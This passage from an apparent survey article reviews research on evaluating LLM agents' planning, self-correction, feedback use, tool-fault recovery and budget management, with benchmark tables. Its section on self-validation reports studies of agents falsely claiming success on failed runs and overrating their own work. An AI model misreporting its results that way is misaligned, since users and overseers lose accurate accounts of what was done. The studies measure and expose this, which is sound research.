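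The ToolSandbox score measures how closely a run matches the expected course of events, on a scale from 0 to 100. The τ²-bench score is an average reward from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark and model | Correct plans, before and after revision | Score without a plan | Score with first plan | Score with revised plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
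| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The revised plan led to better runs in all six comparisons. Since only the plan changed, this is good evidence that plan quality affects execution. But the runs improved much less than the plans did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, the share of correct plans nearly doubled, while reward rose by only 0.07. Agents that start with a bad plan presumably often depart from it or recover, and agents with a good plan can still fail for other reasons.

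The experiment has a serious confound, because the criticism came from Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model that was given the answers. It received a valid sequence of actions and the success criteria for τ²-bench, and the milestones that a run should reach for ToolSandbox. It was told not to reveal any of this, but it still had to explain what was wrong with the plan. A comment such as "the plan never turns the ore into iron" reveals most of the solution without including a reference action. The revised plan may therefore reflect Gemini 3 Pro's help as much as the tested model's planning. Gemini 3 Pro is also the benchmark's main judge, so some of the rise in plan scores may come from rewriting plans to suit that judge.

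As a control, a tester could compare the criticism with an equally long but uninformative message, as in the rescue test of Shao, Fang and colleagues. Another control would be a critic that hasn't seen the answers. Without such controls, the experiment shows that agents benefit from better plans, but not that a model with a higher planning score will be a better agent.

Rezaeian and colleagues found that following a plan can raise an agent's success rate but also lead to invalid tool calls in more of its runs. They tested GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. An agent that acted step by step succeeded in 61% of runs, and 69% of its runs had no invalid tool calls. An agent that followed an unchecked plan succeeded in 94% of runs, but only 47% of its runs had no invalid calls. A third agent, which had a language model check the plan and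 revise it if necessary before acting, also succeeded in 94% of runs, and 94% of its runs had no invalid calls.

So an agent can succeed without a sound plan if it recovers from the resulting errors. With the weaker model Llama-4 Maverick and an unchecked plan, 138 of the 148 successful runs contained at least one invalid call. Checking the plan didn't consistently help on customer service tasks from τ³-bench, a later version of τ²-bench. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the customer's replies may make a plan outdated, which fits ADaPT's results on shopping tasks.

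### Supplying the plan

If an agent has a correct plan and still fails, its planning can't be the cause. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this idea to test how well language models carry out long tasks. The model receives a dictionary that links words to numbers. In each turn, the tester names one or more words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If "river" stands for 4 and "stone" for −2, a model given "river" and then "stone" should answer 4 and then 2.

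The words serve as the plan because they determine what to look up next, and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge the model needs. The model only has to execute the plan by finding the right number, adding it correctly and keeping track of the total. The tester can make the task longer without making any single step harder.

This matters because small error rates add up over a long run. A model that gets 99% of steps right, with independent errors, will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. An observer who saw only the failures might conclude that the model couldn't plan that far ahead, even though the task required no planning.

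Such a clean test leaves out much of what makes execution hard for agents. The dictionary never changes and a lookup never fails. An agent with a perfect plan for milking a cow still has to find a cow, and it may have to change the plan if there isn't one nearby. A good score at adding numbers is therefore weak evidence that an agent can carry out plans in a less predictable environment.

An agent may also fail to carry out its plan because of its harness. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the model first declares what kind of plan it will use: one fixed in advance, one made step by step, one with several levels, or a search among alternatives. The harness then runs the plan with software built for that kind. This raised the success rate on ALFWorld to 92%, from 48% for an agent that wrote a plan and then acted step by step in the usual way. On SWE-bench Verified,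 a test of fixing real software faults, the rate rose only from 36% to 44%. The models still didn't reliably choose the best kind of plan for a task.

The ALFWorld result suggests that when an agent with a plan fails, the model's planning isn't always at fault. However, the special software changed the harness, so the gain doesn't measure how well the model itself can follow a plan. The models also wrote their own plans, so some of the remaining failures may be due to planning.

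Testing the same agent with its own plan and with a correct one would give a more direct answer. Suppose the agent gets milk in 20% of runs with its own plan and in 70% with the correct plan. Better planning could then add up to 50 points, and the remaining 30 would have to come from better execution or an easier environment. MMAU's experiment with Command R came close to this test, but a detailed plan can include steps the executor would otherwise have to work out, and that may have happened there.

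The correct plan may also differ between agents. "Get a bucket" is enough for an agent with a skill that handles all the prerequisites, but another agent needs to be told about the ore, the fuel and the furnace. For this reason, ADaPT splits a task only as far as its executor needs. Giving every agent the same plan will therefore make those that need more detail look worse at execution.

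## Testing whether agents use feedback and check their own work

A Minecraft agent with a correct plan for milking a cow can still fail, for example if its pickaxe breaks before it has mined enough iron for a bucket. Its response depends on several abilities that researchers often group together as "self-correction".

### Four steps after an action

Suppose an agent runs the milking skill without a bucket, and a message comes back that there is no bucket in the inventory. A good response has four steps:

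- Noticing the result: the agent takes in the message instead of carrying on as if the action had worked.
- Judging whether it met the subgoal, which is self-validation: it concludes that it has no milk.
- Explaining the failure, which is self-reflection: it works out that milking requires a bucket.
- Changing the plan, which is feedback adaptation: it makes a bucket before it goes back to the cow.

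An agent can complete any of these steps and fail at the next. It might repeat the message in its notes and still report that it has the milk. It might know that it has no milk but blame the distance to the cow. Or it might write "I need a bucket" and then run the milking skill again. An agent that switches skills after every error will sometimes recover without understanding what went wrong, so a recovery doesn't prove that the agent explained the failure correctly.

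A tester can score the steps separately by supplying the right answer to each one before testing the next. For example, the tester could tell the agent that it has no milk because it has no bucket, then see whether its next action changes. Few tests do this. The critic in Odyssey gives its judgment and explanation in one answer, as does a model taking T-Eval's "review" test. Mazaheri and Mazaheri at least use separate labels for misreading a result and failing to recover, so a developer can see which one ended a run.

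### Changing only the feedback

The cleanest way to test adaptation is to hold the agent's situation fixed and change only what comes back, as in the rescue test of Shao, Fang and colleagues, but with false feedback added. The harness saves a run just after the failed attempt at milking and makes three copies. The agent reads that it has no bucket in one copy, gets an uninformative message in another, and gets a false one in the last, such as that this cow has already been milked. The tester repeats this many times and compares the success rates:

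benefit of feedback = success with informative feedback − success without feedback

harm from wrong feedback = success without feedback − success with wrong feedback

Suppose one agent succeeds in 70% of runs with the informative message, 30% with the empty one and 10% with the false one. Its benefit is 40 points (70 minus 30) and its harm is 20 (30 minus 10). Another agent succeeds in 70%, 65% and 60%, so its benefit and harm are 5 points each. Both agents succeed equally often with the informative message, but the second hardly uses it. A tester needs to measure both benefit and harm, because an agent that believes everything it reads will score high on both.

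In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on agents that answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia pages. They kept the model, prompt, tools and eight-step limit the same and changed only the search results, which were correct, absent or about something else. In HotpotQA, the agent has to combine facts from several pages, and its answer is scored from 0 to 100 by how much it overlaps with the right one. In FEVER, the agent judges whether statements are true, and the score is the percentage it gets right. The models date from 2024.

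| Task and model | Correct results | No results | Wrong results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

If GPT-4o had recognized that the search results were wrong and answered from memory, it could have scored around 53 on HotpotQA, about the same as with no results. Instead it scored 2.8. Scores fell mostly when the results stayed wrong. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 39.1 when only the first search went wrong.

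Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to excessive trust in the tools. That fits the smaller models well, but I think GPT-4o's failures may have another explanation. It used 7.8 of its eight steps on average, so it may often have noticed that the results were useless but kept searching until it ran out of steps instead of changing its plan. The score can't distinguish this from excessive trust. Expressions of doubt aren't a reliable guide either. Qwen2.5-7B's runs failed more often when it hedged more in its first step, so an agent can sound sceptical and still follow the evidence it doubts.

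This design holds the situation fixed only up to the first search. After that, the runs diverge, and the score covers a series of reactions. To measure a single reaction, a tester has to stop the run after the agent's next action.

More feedback doesn't always help. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) compares three kinds of feedback for models that design simulated machines: a score alone, a score with basic comments, and a score with basic comments and details the model had requested, such as which parts broke. The most detailed feedback generally worked best. But in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (2025), small models navigating a grid did worse as the researchers added more kinds of feedback. Tests therefore need a condition without feedback, even when the feedback is accurate.

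### Why a better second attempt proves little

Many experiments let an agent try again after a failure and treat the improvement as evidence that it used the feedback. But agents also improve by retrying blindly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in three attempts 66% of the time, even if it keeps no information from one attempt to the next.

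Self-correction works only if something outside the agent stops it once it has succeeded. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that several well-known results depended on experimenters using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

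Guessing could explain most of that gain. The questions have five options, and the model had up to two chances to revise. Picking at random from the options it hadn't tried would have corrected half of its wrong answers and raised its accuracy to 87.9%. When Huang and colleagues let the model decide whether to keep its answer, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round.

Extra attempts also use extra computation, which can improve results without any feedback. In another experiment, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated grade-school mathematics problems and answered 83.0% correctly after producing nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine independent responses was correct on 88.2%. A fair test of feedback therefore needs a control with the same number of attempts and a similar amount of computation. The ADaPT experiments controlled for attempts by including an agent that tried several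 times without reflecting.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *MINT*, one of the first benchmarks to separate the effect of feedback's content from that of trying again. They tested 20 models on 586 tasks in reasoning, programming and household planning. A model could run Python code and propose two solutions within five turns. In one condition, a simulated user replied to a wrong solution only with "Your answer is wrong." In the other, GPT-4 also wrote suggestions along the way. These suggestions raised success rates by 2 to 17 percentage points, and extra attempts can't explain the gain because the limits were the same in both conditions.

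MINT also reports how much models gained from each additional turn, typically 1 to 8 points. This is harder to interpret because an extra turn can give the model an error message, the result of a calculation or another guess. The results do show that the best model with one turn need not be the best with five. Claude 2 rose from 26.4% with one turn to 39.9% with five, while the cheaper Claude Instant rose from 12.1% to 45.9%. GPT-3.5's rise from 2.7% to 36.2% overstates its improvement, because Wang and colleagues had removed the tasks it could finish within two turns, which guaranteed a low starting score.

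Suggestions from a stronger model can also contain part of the solution. GPT-4 solved 69.5% of the tasks on its own, far more than any other model. But suggestions from a version of CodeLLaMA that was very weak at the tasks also helped GPT-3.5, so useful feedback doesn't have to come from a better problem-solver.

### When a tool breaks

The Agent Planning Benchmark includes 300 cases in which an important tool has just returned an error and the model's list of tools now includes a substitute. The model sees the run up to that point, and each case ends with its next action, which Sun and colleagues classify. The table gives percentages for five models from 2024 and 2025.

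| Model | Uses the substitute | Does something else with another tool | Tries the broken tool again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.7 | 16.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 17.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 28.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 46.3 | 6.3 |

Of the two weakest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash often repeated the failed call, while GPT-4o tended to switch to other tools. Qwen3-VL-235B did as well as GPT-5 here, although it was far worse at writing whole plans. So a model can react well to an obvious obstacle and still plan poorly.

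Sun and colleagues count the substitute as the best choice, which is reasonable but a little strict. Retrying makes sense when a fault may be temporary, and some of the other tools may also have led to a solution. The test also makes the fault easy to notice.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made some tool faults harder to notice. In their benchmark, ToolMaze, agents use simulated tools for 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price and converting it to euros. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either visible, like an error code, or hidden, like a negative stock count. It is also either temporary, so that calling the tool again works, or permanent, so that the agent has to find another route. A quarter of the tasks have no other route, so the agent should stop if the fault is permanent.

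The models received either a standard prompt or one that warned of faulty tools and described ways to recover. Without tool faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%. The table shows their success rates with faults.

| Model and prompt | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, permanent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
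| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warning | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warning | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

The warning seems to have helped with different steps for different kinds of fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can hardly have overlooked an error code, so its improvement on visible, temporary faults probably came from the advice on what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro's jump from 6.8% to 43.3% on hidden, temporary faults suggests that it could recognize an absurd result but usually didn't look for one. To confirm this, Zhu and colleagues would have to test the warning and the advice separately.

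Completing a task takes more than recovering from a fault, so they also report a recovery rate, which is the share of runs reaching the fault in which the agent retried, rerouted or stopped as appropriate. With the warning, the average rate over nine models was 81% for visible, temporary faults and 38% for visible, permanent ones. For hidden faults, it was about 28% for temporary ones and about 18% for permanent ones. An agent that blindly repeats every failed call would do well on visible, temporary faults, so the 38% for visible, permanent faults is a better measure of whether agents change their plans.

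Their measure of wasted effort is less useful. If an agent succeeds, its recovery cost is 1 − c*/c, where c is the number of calls it made after the fault and c* is the smallest number it needed. An agent that needed four calls and made ten scores 0.6. But every failed run scores 1, however few calls it made. The average recovery cost of over 0.7 for hidden, permanent faults therefore mostly reflects how rarely agents recovered from them.

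Zhu and colleagues also compare six open models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in size, the success rate without faults rose by about 18 points and the recovery rate by about 5. They conclude that recovery is a distinct capability. That may be true, but recovery could also have improved more slowly because it is a harder test of the same capability, and six models is a very small sample.

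Other researchers measure how much of the original plan an agent keeps when it makes changes. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compares ways to revise a travel itinerary after a disruption. When several disruptions happened at once, writing a whole new itinerary had the highest success rate with Gemini as the model. For single disruptions, repairing only the affected parts worked about as well and kept more of the original trip, which matters if the traveler has already paid for hotels.

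An agent can also replan too often. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent works with a partner whose intentions it has to guess. Replanning every ten steps led to about the same reward as replanning only when the partner did something the agent didn't expect, but it took far more replans. A test of adaptation should therefore also include cases where the agent should keep its plan.

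### Revising without new information

Models sometimes revise an answer without new feedback. Sun and colleagues had six open models revise their own plans, with or without the benchmark's list of error types in the prompt. With the list, the share of fully correct plans rose by 13 to 29 percentage points. Without it, the change ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. The models could apparently fix many errors once they knew which types to look for.

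When models revised their own next-step choices, their scores fell in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 17 points. Comments from a separate critic never lowered the score. Sun and colleagues suggest that models over-correct short decisions that already take feedback into account.

The starting score matters too. If a is the share of answers that are correct at first, f is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils, then

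change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s.

A model that fixes 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones would gain 29 points from revision if 22% of its answers were correct at first. If 79% were correct, it would gain almost nothing, because it would have few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. InternVL3.5-241B started from almost exactly these scores, the lower on whole plans and the higher on next steps. With the list of error types, it gained 29 points on whole plans and lost 7 on next steps. The starting scores therefore explain most of the contrast, but on next steps the model must also have fixed a smaller share of its errors or spoiled a larger share of its right answers.

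Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2023. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% over two rounds of revision, and Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. The researchers concluded that the models couldn't tell whether their own reasoning was correct.

Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The paper also used two sets of difficult questions, BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives percentages of all questions.

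| Task and model | Correct at first | Correct after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Logical conditions, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| BBEH, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
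| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

The last two columns are the most informative. If a model ignored its first answer and answered again with the same chance of being right, then on average as many answers would change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The results on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam look a lot like this. On the logical conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 17.9% and changed no right answers to wrong ones, which is strong evidence that it was checking its work.

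Revision also helped more on the kinds of BBEH question whose answers were easier to verify. In a word game with no single correct move, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and did worse.

Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a majority vote using the same amount of computation, so some of the gains may come from extra computation. The gains were small for the strongest models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) similarly reports that models trained to reason at length gain little from additional self-correction, perhaps because they already check their work while reasoning. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also includes such models, and cautions that testing an extra revision doesn't isolate the effect of their training.

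The 2023 finding no longer holds in general, but it still roughly describes tasks whose answers a model can't easily check. Agents have an advantage here because they can often check their environment, for example by opening an inventory to see whether it contains milk.

### False claims of success and missed successes

In self-validation, an agent can make a false claim of success, by reporting a failed run as a success, or miss a success, by reporting a successful run as a failure. If the task is to issue a refund, a customer who believes a false claim won't chase the missing money, while an agent that misses its own success may issue the refund twice.

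When most runs succeed, accuracy, the share of runs that an agent judges correctly, hides the difference between an agent that checks its work and one that always reports success. If each agent completes 900 of 1,000 runs, the one that always reports success is still 90% accurate.

| | Always reports success | Checks its work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims of success | 100 of 100 failed runs | 20 of 100 failed runs |
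| Missed successes | 0 of 900 successful runs | 135 of 900 successful runs |
| Accuracy | 90% | 84.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 82.5% |
| Chance that a reported success is real | 90% | 97.5% |

The agent that never checks has the higher accuracy. Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the share of failed runs that the agent recognizes as failures and the share of successful runs that it recognizes as successes. An agent that always gives the same verdict then scores 50%, whatever its success rate. It's still better to report both kinds of error, because their relative importance would differ between a hospital and a video game.

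*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false claims of success in 9,876 customer service runs from τ²-bench, using models from eight families. About 82% of the runs succeeded, so an agent that always claimed success would have looked fairly accurate. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended with a false claim of success and 44% with an admission of failure or a handover to a human. The rest were ambiguous. The share of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking.

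A program assigned these labels by looking for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot" in the agent's last message. It agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. A run counts as a false claim whenever the task failed and the agent said something was done. This rule could wrongly label an agent that processed a refund and truthfully said so, but forgot the customer's change of address.

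False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check whether the phone works. Advani suggests that independent checks discourage false claims, but warns that one such setting isn't enough to establish this.

A claim of success can also come from the harness instead of the model. Advani looked at a second benchmark, AppWorld, in which agents use everyday apps and write "success" or "fail" to a database at the end. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani left them out. The other two, which ran older models such as GPT-4o, wrote "success" in 76% of the failed runs that had a recorded verdict.

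### Judging one's own runs and those of others

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how sure the agent is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for probabilities instead. Three models each attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then explored the changed code, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that the solution was correct. AUC again measures how well the estimates rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

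| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUC after seeing the solution | AUC before any attempt | AUC when told to look for bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The models were overconfident and, as a separate problem, couldn't tell good solutions from bad ones. If a model gave every GPT-5.2-Codex solution a 35% chance of being correct, its average estimate would be exactly right, but its estimates would be useless for deciding which solutions to accept. Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the estimates fell by about the same amount for correct and incorrect solutions, so the instruction didn't help it tell them apart.

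None of the three models did better after seeing the solution than when guessing from the task description. The differences are well within the margin of error for 100 tasks, but there is little sign that the models were checking the work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the model more confident that the solution is correct.

Drops in confidence during a run were no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell over the course of 97% of runs, in successful and failed runs alike. A harness that stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell would therefore have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

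Models might also rate their own work too generously. A test of this has to separate who wrote the work from how it appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed models the same code either as their own earlier turn or as code pasted by a user into a new conversation. When models rated their own code in a new conversation, AUC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the code appeared as the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single turn. The ratings rose mainly for incorrect code.

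Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the code, and weak or absent for code by other models or people. So a developer who tests a model's reviewing on other people's code may overestimate how well it will review its own code.

The AUC of 0.99 in Khullar and colleagues' test is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found, but the tasks were different, and the faulty code in Khullar and colleagues' test was presumably much easier to spot. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is better evidence than either score on its own, because the kind of code and the question stayed the same.

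Kaddour and colleagues also had models judge each other's solutions. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions 19 points higher than its own. All the models were overconfident about both their own and other models' solutions, so favoring their own work can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't solve the problem if that model reads the same misleading record. Advani had five models try to distinguish false claims of success from real ones, and none exceeded an AUC of 0.65, even with the full task requirements. They tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple program that counted words and phrases reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, although it did worse when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks.

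*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) found that a separate judge helps when the record shows whether the work has improved. An agent repeatedly edited its work, and either the agent or a separate judge decided whether each edit was an improvement. On a task where the record didn't show whether the work had improved, the judge accepted 40% of the edits that made it worse. On another task, the agent had to write a web form that met five requirements, such as having an email field and exactly three steps. Anyone could check these by reading the form, and the judge correctly rejected edits that added nothing. The agent accepted its own edits on both tasks.

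## Testing how agents manage limited resources

An agent that checks its work and tries again often makes more progress than one that doesn't, but every extra step uses resources. Researchers use "resource management" to mean two quite different things.

Some resources belong to the task, such as the materials in an Odyssey agent's inventory or the cash and stock of a simulated shop. Others are used up by running the agent: tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes, for which providers charge), tool calls, time, and room in its context (the text a model can take in at once). Money can be either kind, since paying a supplier for cola is part of running a shop, while paying for a web search is a cost of running the agent. An agent can manage one kind carefully and waste the other, for example by mining exactly enough iron for a bucket but writing pages of reasoning before each action.

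### Measuring what an agent spends

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, approximate what an agent consumes in a run as

cost ≈ α × tokens + cost of tools + cost of memory + cost of retries,

where α is the price of one token. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, also distinguish the cost from the budget, which is the limit that someone sets in advance. Costs can be compared in at least four ways:

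- Cost per run is total spending divided by the number of runs, including failures.
- Cost per success is the same total divided by the number of successful runs.
- Cost on commonly solved tasks is an average over only those tasks that every compared agent solved.
- Success at a fixed budget is the share of all runs that succeed without going over the limit.

Averaging cost over successful runs only, as Odyssey does with completion times, can make a weak agent look efficient. Suppose two agents attempt 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. The strong agent solves them all, spending $1 on each easy task and $5 on each hard one. The weak agent solves the easy tasks for $2 each and fails every hard one after spending $4. The average cost of a successful run is then $3 for the strong agent and $2 for the weak one.

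| Measure | Strong agent | Weak agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost of successful runs | $3 | $2 |
| Cost per run | $3 | $3 |
| Cost per success | $3 | $6 |
| Cost on tasks both solved | $1 | $2 |
| Success at a budget of $5 per run | 100% | 50% |

The weak agent looks a third cheaper in the first row because its expensive failures don't count, although it costs twice as much on the same easy tasks. The other measures have weaknesses too. An agent that solved the easy tasks for $1 each and gave up on the hard ones at no cost would have a cost per success of $1. Cost on commonly solved tasks leaves out the hard tasks, where careful spending may matter most. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing agents either on success at the same budget or on cost at a similar level of success.

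### Finding the cheapest tools

The Agent Planning Benchmark includes a test of how much agents spend on tools, using invented prices. Sun and colleagues gave each original tool a price of 1 to 5 and added 5 to 10 new tools per task. Some of the new tools do two or three steps for less than the separate tools would cost, and others are traps. In a video task, one tool identifies the phases of a ritual for 3 and another analyzes emotions for 2. A combined tool does both for 4, while a trap costs 8 and provides detailed data about a single frame. Sun and colleagues instructed the models to find the cheapest plan that would work.

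| Model | Correct plans | Average cost, all plans | Average cost, correct plans | Average cost, tasks all five solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 12.54 | 12.65 | 12.94 |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 13.21 | 13.35 | 13.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5% | 13.70 | 13.86 | 13.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 14.40 | 13.98 | 14.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.5% | 15.40 | 16.02 | 16.15 |

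The last column gives the fairest comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 paid 25% more than Gemini 3 Pro for the same tasks, while the other models were within about 8% of Gemini 3 Pro.

Sun and colleagues started from 106 tasks that all five models had already solved in their original form. This makes it more likely that the test measures attention to cost, but it leaves out tasks that were hard for even one of the models. Some of the earlier successes were probably lucky, so accuracy would have dropped somewhat on a second attempt even without the new tools. It is unclear how many tasks the percentages are based on, because none of them corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 106. They would fit a sample of 57 tasks, in which case the best and worst models are only five tasks apart.

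*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests how models spend money on tools when planning travel. Each basic tool does one step, such as searching for hotels, and has a random price between 15 and 25. A combined tool does several consecutive steps, and its price is the sum of the basic tools' prices plus or minus a random amount. Prices differ from task to task, so a model can't memorize the cheapest sequence of tools. The table shows results for tasks with five steps.

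| Model | Completed the task | Took exactly the cheapest route | Average overspending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 96% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 84% | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 34% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 14% | 1.18 |

The models completed about equally many tasks but differed greatly in how often they found the cheapest route, although missing it added little to the total cost. Qwen3-32B missed it two thirds of the time but overspent by only about 0.1%, since five steps cost around 100 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overspending fell from 0.31 to 0.015 when Qian and colleagues left out runs with redundant calls, so most of it came from unnecessary calls rather than from choosing an expensive route.

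### Changing the budget or the prices

An agent manages a budget if its behavior changes sensibly when the budget changes. With little money it should prefer cheap tools and skip optional checks, and with more it should pay for information that is likely to improve the answer. An agent that spends $1 on every task, whether its limit is $1 or $20, is cheap but ignores the budget. A tester can check for this by repeating the same tasks with different limits or prices.

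Liu, Wang and colleagues tested how an agent manages a limited number of tool calls. Their agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and opened pages to answer difficult questions from the BrowseComp set. Each of the two tools had its own limit. In one condition, a "budget tracker" showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
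| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Without the tracker, the agent hardly searched more when its limit rose from 30 to 100 calls. The model may not be the cause, since the harness didn't show it how many calls it had left. With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls, the agent did about as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no tracker, at 31% lower cost.

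Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to budget awareness. But raising the limit from 10 to 100 added 1.8 points to the accuracy of the agent with the tracker, bringing it to 14.6%, and 2.3 points to the accuracy of the agent without it. So in this range the tracker improved accuracy without making the agent more responsive to the budget. The tracker also came with advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, which may account for some of the gain. At still higher limits, only the agent with the tracker kept improving, which is better evidence of budget management. Showing the agent a false count could test whether it reacts to the number or just benefits from the advice.

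In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) limited how much money an agent could spend. They used 765 tasks with about 20 tools each, priced at random between 5 and 50 per call. The budget was 50, which doesn't cover two calls at the average price. A run that went over budget counted as a failure, however good its answer was.

| Model and condition | Success | Stayed within budget | Average spending |
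| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no cost information | 19.1% | 34.5% | 102.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told prices and spending | 30.9% | 67.2% | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 nano, no cost information | 18.1% | 24.7% | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 nano, told prices and spending | 48.5% | 87.6% | 38.1 |
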